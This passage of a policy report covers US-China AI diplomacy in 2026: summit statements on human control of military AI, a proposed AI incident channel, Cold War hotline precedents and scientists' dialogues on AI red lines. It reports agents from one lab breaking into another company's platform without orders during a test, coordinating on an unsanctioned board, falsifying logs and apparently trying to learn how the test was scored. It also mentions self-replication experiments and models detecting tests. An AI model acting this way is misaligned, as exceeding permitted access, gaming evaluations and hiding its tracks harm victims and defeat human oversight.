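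Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to Ng, Trump's opening remarks covered shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, Iran's nuclear programme and sales of American farm goods. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told her that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and might build trust for harder subjects. Xi again asked for AI to stay under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Xi's request with Trump's warning in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation.

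Back in Washington the next day, Trump surprised reporters by announcing that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He said super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, calls this one of the trip's significant changes but notes that nobody said what the guardrails would be, when negotiators would write them or how they would apply. Eight weeks earlier, Trump had said that the Justice Department was a sufficient guardrail. His new position goes further than anything in the September texts, but it commits neither country to anything until officials put it in writing.

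Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, and the three leaders, whose countries are the largest nuclear powers, signed a declaration that nuclear war must never be fought. The points listed in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) include a dialogue on nuclear risks, without a date, but nothing on AI. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI, but it may have been describing what they said at the meeting rather than the text. Either way, the pledge would carry little weight, since Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. The reported points also include no Russian promise to match the Lima statement.

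Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for them to sign there. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so trade will probably take up much of the meeting. If officials have drafted any of the joint guardrails by then, those are the obvious AI item to discuss.

### The military understanding

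The most consequential claim about Shenzhen is Bessent's account of what the two presidents agreed on military AI. He told CNBC on 20 November that both had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", The Straits Times reports. In the same interview, he also ruled out SI that is "autonomous for major military actions" and said people should always have a part in "any military decisions" it makes. A promise to involve humans in any military decision is broader than one limited to major operations. It would cover a machine's choice of one truck as a target, which few officers would call a major operation.

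The Chinese account is much less specific. Rediff quotes Xinhua as saying that Xi told Trump the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". That passage does not mention the military. It also reports a proposal by Xi, whereas Bessent described something both men had accepted.

This does not show that Bessent invented the agreement, since Chinese readouts are often vaguer than American ones. The Chinese readout from May did not mention AI, although the foreign ministry later confirmed that the presidents had agreed on a dialogue. Liu found the same pattern in trade, where the American fact sheet named rare earths and the main Chinese readout did not. "Human control" could also cover weapons. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, Beijing said that weapons should remain under human control and that people should be able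 to halt them at any time.

Still, the evidence is weaker than it was for Lima in 2024, when both governments put the same promise in writing within a day. For 2026 there is only a broad phrase from Beijing and the US Treasury secretary's recollection. This is enough to conclude that both leaders favour human control of AI, but not yet that China has accepted a rule about military operations.

Even if China has accepted it, "involved" could mean almost anything. Three cases show how much depends on that word.

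**Approving a whole campaign.** Suppose a president orders a month of air strikes and leaves software to choose the targets, timing and weapons. The president's order counts as human involvement. Both countries already meet this standard, because no government intends to let software start a war. The other side's only way to check would be to look for the visible political decisions that usually begin wars. The promise would still exclude one real danger, a system that answers a supposed attack with a large one before any leader knows. But a commander who had approved automatic retaliation a year earlier could claim to have been involved in that response too.

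Approving each strike would require an officer to see each target and agree before a weapon fires. The officer would need a working radio link, enough information to judge the target, and time. If software proposes 600 targets a day and ten officers work 12-hour shifts, they have 12 minutes for each target. If it proposes 6,000, they have 72 seconds. An officer who approves everything the screen shows is involved in the strike but doesn't control it. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they had spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by a system called Lavender. The Israeli army disputed the account and said that its analysts examined targets independently.

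Jamming makes this case harder because a drone that loses contact with its operator must either give up the attack or proceed without human approval, and a military that expects heavy jamming will want it to proceed. Inspectors could test whether a captured or borrowed drone fires without an approval message, but they could not rule out a software update the next day that removed the requirement. Each military would have logs of who approved what, but it would be very unlikely to show them to a rival during a war, when they would matter.

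A missile that skims the sea may become visible to a ship's radar only about 25 kilometres away. At 900 metres a second, it arrives in 28 seconds. Navies therefore have defences with automatic modes that detect, track and fire without human approval for each shot. Human involvement here means that an officer turns on the automatic mode, sets the area in which it may fire, watches it and can turn it off. If a rule required approval for each shot, crews would have to break it or lose the ship.

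Requiring a person to approve the shot would not always prevent a mistake either. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery near the Iraqi border classified a returning British Tornado jet as a hostile missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, trusted the system and fired, killing both airmen. The other side can see which ships and bases carry such defences, but not whether the automatic mode is on.

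The table applies the four published wordings to these cases. It shows whether each wording would require a person's decision at the time.

| Wording | Whole campaign | Each strike | Each missile interception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessent: humans involved in "any military decisions" | Yes | Yes | Yes, which is impractical |
| Bessent: AI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Yes | Only if the strike is major | Probably not |
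| Bessent: no "major military operation" launched without a human | Yes | No | No |
| Xinhua: AI "remains under human control" | Probably | Unclear | No, if a person can stop the system |

Only the campaign column is close to unanimous, and the promise changes least in that case. The militaries' own policies support the same conclusion. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every shot. In a 2022 working paper for a United Nations expert group, China described unacceptable weapons as those that, among other things, act without human intervention from start to finish and cannot be stopped, so a drone with an off switch would not fit the description even if nobody ever used the switch.

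A more useful agreement would specify which cases it covers. The two militaries could exempt defence against incoming missiles, require a named officer to approve any strike on the other country's forces, and forbid standing orders for automatic retaliation. Neither side could verify most of this in advance, but after a shooting incident at sea, one could ask the other which officer had approved the shot and learn something from a refusal to answer. Bessent's wording does not settle whether a single shot counts, so it gives a commander no basis for asking such a question.

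### What the talks depend on

The Treasury's leadership helps the dialogue in the short run, partly because Bessent's range of responsibilities lets him make bargains that a State Department envoy could not. He already deals with He Lifeng on trade and will chair a new Board of Investment. Cory Combs, one of the specialists in DigiChina, expects this new role to give the Treasury more say over which Chinese technology counts as too sensitive to enter the United States. Bessent has also favoured modest, voluntary guardrails within an administration divided over regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times.

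The same arrangement ties AI to the trade dispute. If the truce collapses in January, the two men responsible for the AI dialogue will also be fighting over tariffs. Neither commands soldiers or regulates developers, so they would need other departments to carry out a promise about either. Putting diplomats in charge would not solve these problems by itself. Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva talks, with the Chinese regulators present, and those talks ended after one meeting.

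No published description of the dialogue lists chips as a topic. Leaving them out avoids an argument that neither side can win, and it seems to have worked in November, when the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the APEC summit in Shenzhen and Xi still met Trump. But Xi was hosting the summit and had an unusually strong reason to avoid a quarrel that week, so he may be less patient at other times.

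Adding chips to the agenda might also gain Washington less than American advocates of a bargain expect. Lee says Chinese security officials distrust American chips and that Beijing delayed earlier purchases of Nvidia's H200, even though Chinese AI companies want the computing power. Bessent said in November that Chinese orders for the H200 were still few. KJZZ reports that Trump now says he wants to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none. A new American chip restriction is therefore more likely to end the dialogue than leaving chips off the agenda. Beijing could retaliate by suspending the talks, as it suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan.

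The greater weakness is that the talks depend on Trump and Xi. "As long as you and I are in charge," Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "we are never going to have a problem." Trump must leave office in January 2029, and nothing the two men have agreed on AI binds the next president. He also went from wanting no new guardrails to wanting joint ones in eight weeks, and could change his mind again as quickly. After Republican losses in the November midterm elections, he faces a less friendly Congress, which could bar the Treasury from spending money on the talks, as an earlier Congress did with the White House science office.

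Frequent summits have hidden this weakness so far. Each summit in 2026 gave officials a deadline, and they produced first an agreement to talk, then a name and a channel, and then a disputed sentence about weapons. Presidents cannot keep meeting every two or three months, so the dialogue will need officials who meet even when no summit is coming. The best early sign of this would be a scheduled session in 2027 between the Chinese regulators who went to Geneva and the Commerce Department staff who test AI models.

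## A channel for warning of AI incidents

Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. Officials would need it most when no summit is near. Either government could use it to warn or question the other, which should stop an accident from looking like an attack and help the affected country limit the damage. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that the major powers distrust each other so deeply that they could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation.

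### What the two governments have disclosed

The proposal Bessent made to He Lifeng in New York on 20 September covered AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The Chinese readout of the meeting did not mention the proposal.

Each government then announced the agreement in a single sentence. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sentences, which promise only a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House did not define an incident, as Stan notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). According to Arab48, it also did not name the agencies that would run the channel or explain how the channel would operate. Before the summit, Bessent had given uncontrollable behavior by agents and cyberattacks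 by non-state groups as two examples of the risks under discussion.

There has been little sign of progress since. A week after the announcement, the headline of Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) still described the system as something Washington would propose. According to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), Bessent spoke of a direct channel again on 10 November but did not say whether it was operational. His account of the Shenzhen meeting ten days later, as reported by The Straits Times, did not mention the channel. The public evidence shows that the two governments agreed to build a channel, but not whether it exists.

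It is also unclear which channel would handle a military accident, because the two armed forces are to have their own arrangement for crisis communication. A drone that strayed because of faulty software could fall under either, and each office might expect the other to call.

### Earlier lines and their record

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct line the following June and opened it on 30 August 1963. The line was a pair of teleprinters, though people still call it the red telephone, and Berkowitz notes that some have compared the AI channel to it. Each side wrote in its own language, so translators worked from an exact text and leaders had time to think. Operators tested the link every hour. Its weak point was the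 cable, which a bulldozer once cut in Denmark and a farmer once ploughed up in Finland.

The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake, and President Johnson sent aircraft towards it. He used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war. This is the closest precedent for an AI warning, because Johnson was explaining something the Soviets could see and might misread. But leaders could also send falsehoods over the hotline. In 1979, President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, which Carter publicly called false.

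A US-Soviet agreement of 1971 required each government to notify the other immediately over the hotline of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, if it could create a risk of nuclear war. They also had to do so if their missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create such a risk.

The United States and the Soviet Union had a mixed record of notifying other countries of dangerous incidents. In November 1979, American computers falsely showed a massive Soviet attack because training data had got into the live system. Brezhnev complained to Carter five days later, after the story had reached the press. Moscow admitted the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 only after Swedish monitors had picked up the radiation. But that October, when a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles caught fire off Bermuda, Gorbachev informed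 Reagan the next day and assured him there was no danger of a launch or a nuclear explosion.

American and Chinese defence officials have had a direct telephone link since 2008. Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, said in 2021 that on the few occasions when Americans had used a hotline to China, it had rung for hours in an empty room. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Beijing refused because, its defence ministry later said, Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

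Calls between the two militaries have sometimes worked. In October 2020 and January 2021 General Mark Milley, the top American officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States was not about to attack. He later testified that intelligence had shown Chinese leaders feared it might. There is less evidence that the cyber hotline has helped. Barack Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 on a ministerial dialogue about cybercrime, with a hotline for disputes over requests for help. The dialogue lapsed after 2017, and no public account describes the hotline settling a crisis.

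Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* offers a possible reason for the difference in attitudes. It argues that in the earlier official AI talks, the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk, while China saw the talks more as a pillar of the whole relationship, like its climate dialogue with Washington. China suspended the climate dialogue in 2022. If Beijing thinks of the incident channel in the same way, it may close the channel during the kind of crisis the channel is meant for.

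### From detection to follow-up

Someone has to notice an incident before a government can warn of it. The developer can see what its agents did, and the victim can see the intrusion, but both governments may be unaware of it. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing deadlines differ widely. California gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Since November 2025, China has required most network operators to report a significant cyber incident within four hours. A Chinese ministry could therefore know about an intruder in a Chinese system long before Washington knew whose agent it was. An incident may also go unreported if the agent has falsified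 the logs, or if the company fears a lawsuit more than it fears breaking the reporting rule.

The next decision is whether the event is serious enough to report. A duty officer with written criteria can decide in minutes, while a committee of agencies may take days and will be tempted to wait for certainty. Two levels of notice would help, one for technicians and one for leaders, because leaders who received every notice would soon ignore them. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says both presidents should quickly be told of any incident affecting nuclear command systems or infrastructure of similar importance.

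Attribution takes longer, because investigators have to establish which system acted, who was running it and whether anyone intended the result. They can answer the first two questions from logs, but the third depends on what people told the system to do. It is better for a government to send what it knows and say how sure it is than to wait for all the answers, by which time the warning may be useless. This holds only if officials don't deny responsibility before they have checked, because a confident denial that turns out to be wrong would discredit the next message as well.

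The message should follow a form agreed in advance, in both languages. It should give the time, the systems affected, whether the agent is still running, what the recipient can do now and when the next update will come, but not how the model was trained. Free wording can be misread. *Anquan*, for example, means both safety and security, so a Chinese reader cannot tell from the word whether the sender means a fault or an attack.

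Who receives a warning matters as much as its content. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks the main questions are how the text defines an incident and "who sits at each end". Bessent and He Lifeng have political weight, but a finance ministry is poorly suited to staffing a channel overnight. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps inside existing AI safety institutions. They would need a way to wake a senior official and the authority to tell a hospital to disconnect its network. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with the staffing problem in 1988 by opening round-the-clock centres that exchanged routine arms-control notices, so staff handled real messages all the time, not only in emergencies.

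The recipient of a warning has to know that it is genuine. AI can imitate an official's voice, so a telephone call is weak proof. A text with a cryptographic signature is safer if the two sides exchange the keys in person. The United States and the Soviet Union did much the same for their hotline in 1963, when each government delivered coding tapes through its embassy. The channel also needs a second route in case the incident disables the network that carries the message.

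The reply should begin by acknowledging receipt of the warning, without conceding anything else. Austin's call in 2023 failed because the Chinese side was unwilling to talk. A written warning needs only a working machine to receive it and someone to read it, so a government that is too angry to talk can still learn that an AI agent is out of control. The sender will still have to plan for getting no reply.

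Joint follow-up means comparing logs, agreeing on what happened and rehearsing for the next incident. This stage looks the most like governance, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". It also requires one side to show the other technical evidence, and Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how it protects sensitive information. The two governments could start with exercises based on invented incidents, which would reveal procedures but no real systems. The World Internet Conference lists post-incident review and cross-border exercises among the clearest gaps in the 24 countries it assessed.

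### What should count as an incident

Most proposed definitions depend either on how much harm an AI system does or on what it gains access to. The table applies six of them to the attack on Hugging Face. Two are predictions that Triolo and Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, made to VOA about what the two governments would choose. The other four come from official or published texts.

| Source | Test | Would the attack count? |
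|---|---|---|
| American proposal, September 2026 | Amounts to a national security event | Depends on the government's judgement |
| Triolo | An agent enters websites or other internet resources without authorisation | Yes |
| Chan | Serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutdown | Probably not |
| World Internet Conference | Injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property | Probably, if it caused losses |
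| California law | Includes loss of control causing death or injury, and deception of the developer that raises catastrophic risk | Unclear |
| EU AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of infrastructure, or breach of rights law | Unclear |

A test based on harm excludes near misses and may be met only when it is too late for a warning. It can also be too broad, since under the World Internet Conference's wording a chatbot that gave one customer costly advice would have caused an AI incident. Triolo's trigger applies earlier, but software constantly probes foreign websites, and if a duty officer reported every unauthorised entry, the important reports would be hard to find.

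The 1971 agreement suggests a better approach. Its test was whether an event could create a risk of war, which depends partly on what the other side might think, rather than how much damage the event had done. For AI, a government could have a duty to report when a system acting outside its operator's instructions has entered, or is likely to enter, computer systems in the other country. The duty would apply only if the other government might mistake this for an attack or could reduce the harm by acting at once. An agent inside a hospital network in the other country would meet that test even if no patient had been harmed. Governments would not have to report an agent that misbehaved inside a sealed American laboratory, though officials could still discuss it in the ordinary dialogue.

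A second clause could cover criminals and terrorists who use AI to attack either country, since Bessent raised that danger. Including the two states' own cyber operations would be pointless, because neither would report them. Wu also asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify. A theft would qualify only if the thieves looked likely to use the model against the other country. A crash caused by trading agents would need its own wording, because the agents might have had permission to use every system they entered.

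### The Hugging Face attack as a test

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Suppose the victim had instead been a Chinese platform, with the same dates and the incident channel already working. Suppose also that OpenAI told the US government on 20 July what it had found.

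| Date | What Washington could truthfully have told Beijing | What Beijing might have assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Nothing unprompted. If asked: "We don't know what this is and are checking." | An American intelligence operation |
| 16 July | After checking with its agencies: "We did not order this. We are asking our developers to search their records." | A routine denial, to gain time |
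| 20 July | "An American company's agents probably did this during a test. The company is containing them. We don't yet know the full extent." | An honest account, or a cover story that took four days to prepare |

Beijing's suspicions would have been reasonable. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on 26 August that the attackers came from a group of about 1,200 agents that had been exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board. An attack by hundreds of coordinated intruders that falsify logs looks like the work of a state. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, but in July nobody could have given Beijing that explanation with much confidence.

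Washington could not have warned Beijing before or during the attack because it did not know about it. The channel would have been more useful for Beijing to ask Washington about the attack. If Chinese officials had sent the intruders' network addresses as soon as the victim found them, Washington could have passed them to American developers and cloud companies, and OpenAI might have recognised its own agents before 20 July. A channel limited to admissions by the responsible country could not have carried this evidence.

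Even on 20 July, Beijing would have wanted more than an assurance. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other in such a case that no deliberate attack was under way. OpenAI's logs would help if they matched the victim's own records. It would help more if Washington disclosed a way into the platform that the Chinese had not yet found. That would not prove innocence, but an intelligence service using an accident as a cover story would be reluctant to give up access it still wanted.

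### Reasons to keep quiet

A government that warns a rival of an AI incident reveals that a laboratory failed to contain its agents, and perhaps what those agents can break into. After the September summit, Trump said of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up", CBS News reports. Disclosure does little harm after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because the victim already knows about the breach and the company later published more than an urgent warning would need. It does more harm when nobody has noticed the accident, and the government then has to weigh that harm against the chance that the other side will discover the intrusion on its own and assume the worst.

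Either side could also use the channel to deceive. A government might pass off a real attack as an accident, or send a false alarm to make the other disconnect important systems and watch how it responds. In February 2023, China said its balloon was a civilian weather airship blown off course, and Washington did not believe it. A recipient should treat a warning as a lead to investigate and should never lower its defences because of one. This limits the effect of any single lie, but also of honest messages, especially early on. A long record of accurate small notices would justify more trust in the channel, but that trust would also make one large lie more likely to succeed.

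The hardest objection is that a government may not know what its companies' systems have done. A duty to report would shorten the delay only after the company had found out, which took OpenAI a week from the end of the attack. The problem is worse with open-weight models. If someone downloads a Chinese model and runs it on a rented server in a third country, neither the developer nor Beijing may have any record of it. Beijing could truthfully say only that the model was Chinese and that it did not know who was running it. American investigators would then have to try to identify the user through the company that rented out the server.

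## Unofficial talks among scientists and former officials

Scientists proposed international reporting of AI incidents two years before Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for it. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, Chinese, American and other researchers asked governments to set up authorities that could detect AI incidents and plan a joint response. People outside government can work on such ideas before any official is ready to defend them, though it is much harder to show that officials later took an idea from them.

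### How a dialogue runs

Unofficial talks need an organiser that both sides accept. The best-known series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), began in October 2023, when the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley), and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang (both of Tsinghua University in Beijing) brought colleagues to Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, organises the meetings with local partners. It began as part of FAR.AI, a safety research group, and became independent in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

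The Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. This protects the dialogues from developers who want weak rules. A suspicious Chinese official could still object that an American charity is paying, since the Packard Foundation's grant record, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

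Participants include governance scholars, younger researchers, a few people from companies, and famous scientists, who can get a minister's attention. Many unofficial meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This allows a Chinese engineer, for example, to describe a weakness in his country's regulation without being named in a newspaper. But outsiders have to rely on the organisers' account of what happened.

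At the International Dialogues, participants discuss the risks, write a statement and sign it, all within a few days. Every signatory has to accept the text, so the statements tend to leave out the most divisive subjects. For example, the statements from Ditchley, Beijing, Venice and London do not mention American chip controls.

Translation creates further problems. At Ditchley the English text called AI safety a "global public good", while the Chinese called it a shared global interest, a weaker term that does not imply anyone should pay for it. The Venice translators used the standard Chinese term for a public good. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the London statement in both languages. The English text puts trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, but the official Chinese translation puts the figures at hundreds of billions of dollars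 and tens of millions of lives. The recommendations do not depend on those numbers, but a similar error in a threshold for reporting incidents would matter.

The scientists then take the text to officials. In Beijing, they finished it on the first day and presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The organisers say that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but do not name them. Around the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, as well as a vice minister of science. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that the official summaries do not specify which risks they discussed. The organisers describe no comparable session with senior American officials.

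### Five meetings

The table lists the main requests from each meeting. The first four counts come from the signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, and the numbers of signatories based in China come from the affiliations given there. The Venice list omits Ya-Qin Zhang, although IDAIS elsewhere names him as a signatory of that statement.

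| Meeting | Signatories | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | 19, of whom 4 worked in China. They included the four founders, Max Tegmark of MIT and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Registration of powerful models, outside audits, shutdown of any system that crosses a red line |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24, of whom 13 worked in China. Hinton, Fu Ying, Xue Lan and the head of Zhipu AI joined | Five red lines, registration of large training runs, international audits of national rules |
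| Venice, September 2024 | 31, of whom 11 worked in China. Former Irish president Mary Robinson and Sam Bowman of Anthropic joined | Emergency agreements, proof of safety before release, global funds for research on safety and verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32, of whom 15 worked in China. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and a co-founder of the developer StepFun joined | Tests before and after release, red lines that others can verify, research on AI that is safe by design |
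| London, April 2026 | The four founders and others | Testing and delayed release of models with dangerous hacking ability, screening of DNA orders, sharing of warnings about threats |

The signatories made requests of governments and developers but promised nothing themselves. At both Ditchley and Beijing, they asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, signed the Beijing statement, but it did not oblige Zhipu to spend anything.

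The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces the Ditchley statement, which presents loss of control as a danger of future systems. By the Shanghai meeting, the signatories thought some existing systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". The London statement concentrates on criminals and terrorists, and predicts that by about April 2027 people with very few resources will have some of the hacking abilities of a state. It adds that delaying a release is especially important for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them. This advice affects Chinese developers more than most American ones, so it matters somewhat that Yao and Zhang signed the statement.

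### The Beijing red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names five kinds of behaviour or ability that AI systems should not have.

**Self-replication and self-improvement.** An AI must not be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. The ban also covers building a different system that is at least as capable. Because the rule requires help as well as approval, a laboratory that let an AI design its successor and only signed off on the result would arguably break it. Researchers at Fudan University reported in December 2024 that two open-weight models had copied themselves, one in half of the trials and the other in 90 per cent. The researchers had told the models to do this and given them the tools, so the experiment showed that they could copy themselves but not that they were inclined to. One of the researchers,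 Xudong Pan, signed the Shanghai statement seven months later.

**Power seeking.** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". This is the vaguest of the five, because the signatories gave no test for "unduly". An agent that opens extra accounts to finish a task gains a little power, as does a trading program that makes money for its owner.

No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Evaluators can measure the increase in ability by giving one group a model and another only the internet, then comparing how well they do on harmless stand-in tasks. Governments would still have to agree on how large a difference counts as substantial.

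The red line on cyberattacks is that no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without orders in July 2026, though it is debatable whether the losses were serious enough to cross the line. But the text forbids the ability itself, so a regulator would not have to wait for a loss. By April 2026 the London signatories believed that some frontier systems could perform attacks that had once taken specialists weeks. If the line is taken literally, developers have probably already crossed it, and they still offer such systems, with limits on who can use them.

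**Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines. Without this rule, tests for those four would be of little use, since models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

The signatories also proposed a way to enforce the lines. Governments would register the largest models and training runs, and developers would have to show that their systems would stay within the limits. International auditors would examine each country's rules, and a country that failed the audit would lose access to foreign markets. That would be a serious penalty for any exporter, but the US and Chinese governments would both have to let foreigners judge their regulators, which neither has offered to do.

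### Other kinds of talks

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Former officers, diplomats and defence officials play a larger part in it than computer scientists, and they discuss weapons and crises. John Allen, a retired American general who then headed Brookings, and Fu Ying published companion essays in 2020 on limiting the military dangers of AI. The two institutions later produced a joint glossary of AI terms, which may help negotiators who use the same words for different things.

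Companies have also held private talks. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation that works mainly on conflicts in the Middle East, arranged the meetings, and the American, British and Chinese governments reportedly knew about them. Because company staff worked inside the laboratories, they could describe how those laboratories handled risks, which academics cannot, but they also had more commercial secrets to protect.

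In July 2025, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Tsinghua centres and two Oxford groups held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, a topic closer to that of the later incident channel. People from industry, universities and international organisations took part. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which suits awkward questions, such as who in Beijing would answer an emergency call at night, but leaves little evidence of what participants learned.

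Singapore has tried to get agreement on research instead of regulation. More than 100 researchers from 11 countries met there in April 2025 and wrote *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). It divides safety research into three areas: measuring the risks of AI systems, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and monitoring and controlling systems in use. Its authors include Xue Lan, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng Yi from China, and Robert Trager of Oxford. They argue that rivals can share some safety research because each benefits regardless of who is ahead, much as competing aircraft makers benefit from sharing information about crashes.

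The Singapore text is easier to sign than the Beijing red lines because it doesn't propose that governments restrict anything. It is also easier to act on, since a funder can choose a topic from its list without waiting for a treaty. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) names participants from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, South Korea's AI safety institute and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which tests models for the Chinese government. Singapore, a small state that trades with both China and the United States, got them all to take part while the two governments were arguing about chips.

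### Where the ideas went

Some ideas moved from governments to scientists. China began registering public AI services in August 2023, two months before the Ditchley scientists called for compulsory registration. In October 2023, President Biden ordered American developers to report their largest training runs, five months before the Beijing signatories proposed something similar. Experts discussed human control of nuclear weapons in unofficial talks before Biden and Xi endorsed it in 2024, but the Pentagon had already made it American policy in 2022.

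The evidence of influence is stronger for the red lines. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Brian Tse of Concordia AI urged governments to agree on red lines for risks that the world might find intolerable. Companies there promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without further safeguards. But Anthropic had published its own capability thresholds in September 2023, before the first dialogue, so the companies could have copied those instead. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), cites both the Ditchley and the Beijing statements. This shows that people in an official body had read the statements, but not that the body had adopted them.

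In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published a risk framework with warning lines for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and deception, which match four of the five Beijing subjects. Tse and two of the laboratory's scientists signed the Shanghai statement the same week. The overlap makes some influence likely, but American developers' policies already had similar lists.

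The best-documented case is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as a victory for Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks, and as evidence that foreign ideas about safety can spread into China without a treaty. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, an official at China's planning commission, confirmed that several institutions had set up the association "with the support of the government". Yao, Fu Ying and Xue Lan are prominent in both the association and the dialogues, though Carnegie credits their work over many years rather than any one statement. Carnegie co-hosts such talks and its president signed the Venice statement, so it has some interest in finding that the talks work.

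Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control of AI in a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, apparently for the first time. Specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* doubt that he meant what the scientists mean by it. An essay in the Party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech had treated human control more broadly, as preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. The scientists may have spread the phrase among officials, but by then American developers' warnings had also spread it.

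There is no public evidence that the Venice statement or the Shanghai workshop led to the incident channel. Anthropic's Mythos model and the Hugging Face attack gave both governments an urgent reason to want one. If the unofficial work helped, it was probably by making a few advisers on each side familiar with the problem before their leaders asked about it.

### The Pugwash precedent

The Beijing signatories recalled that scientific and governmental coordination "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" during the Cold War. The obvious precedent is the Pugwash conferences, which began in July 1957 when 22 scientists from both sides met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist, paid for the meeting. Participants attended as individuals, although the Soviet authorities decided which Soviet scientists could travel.

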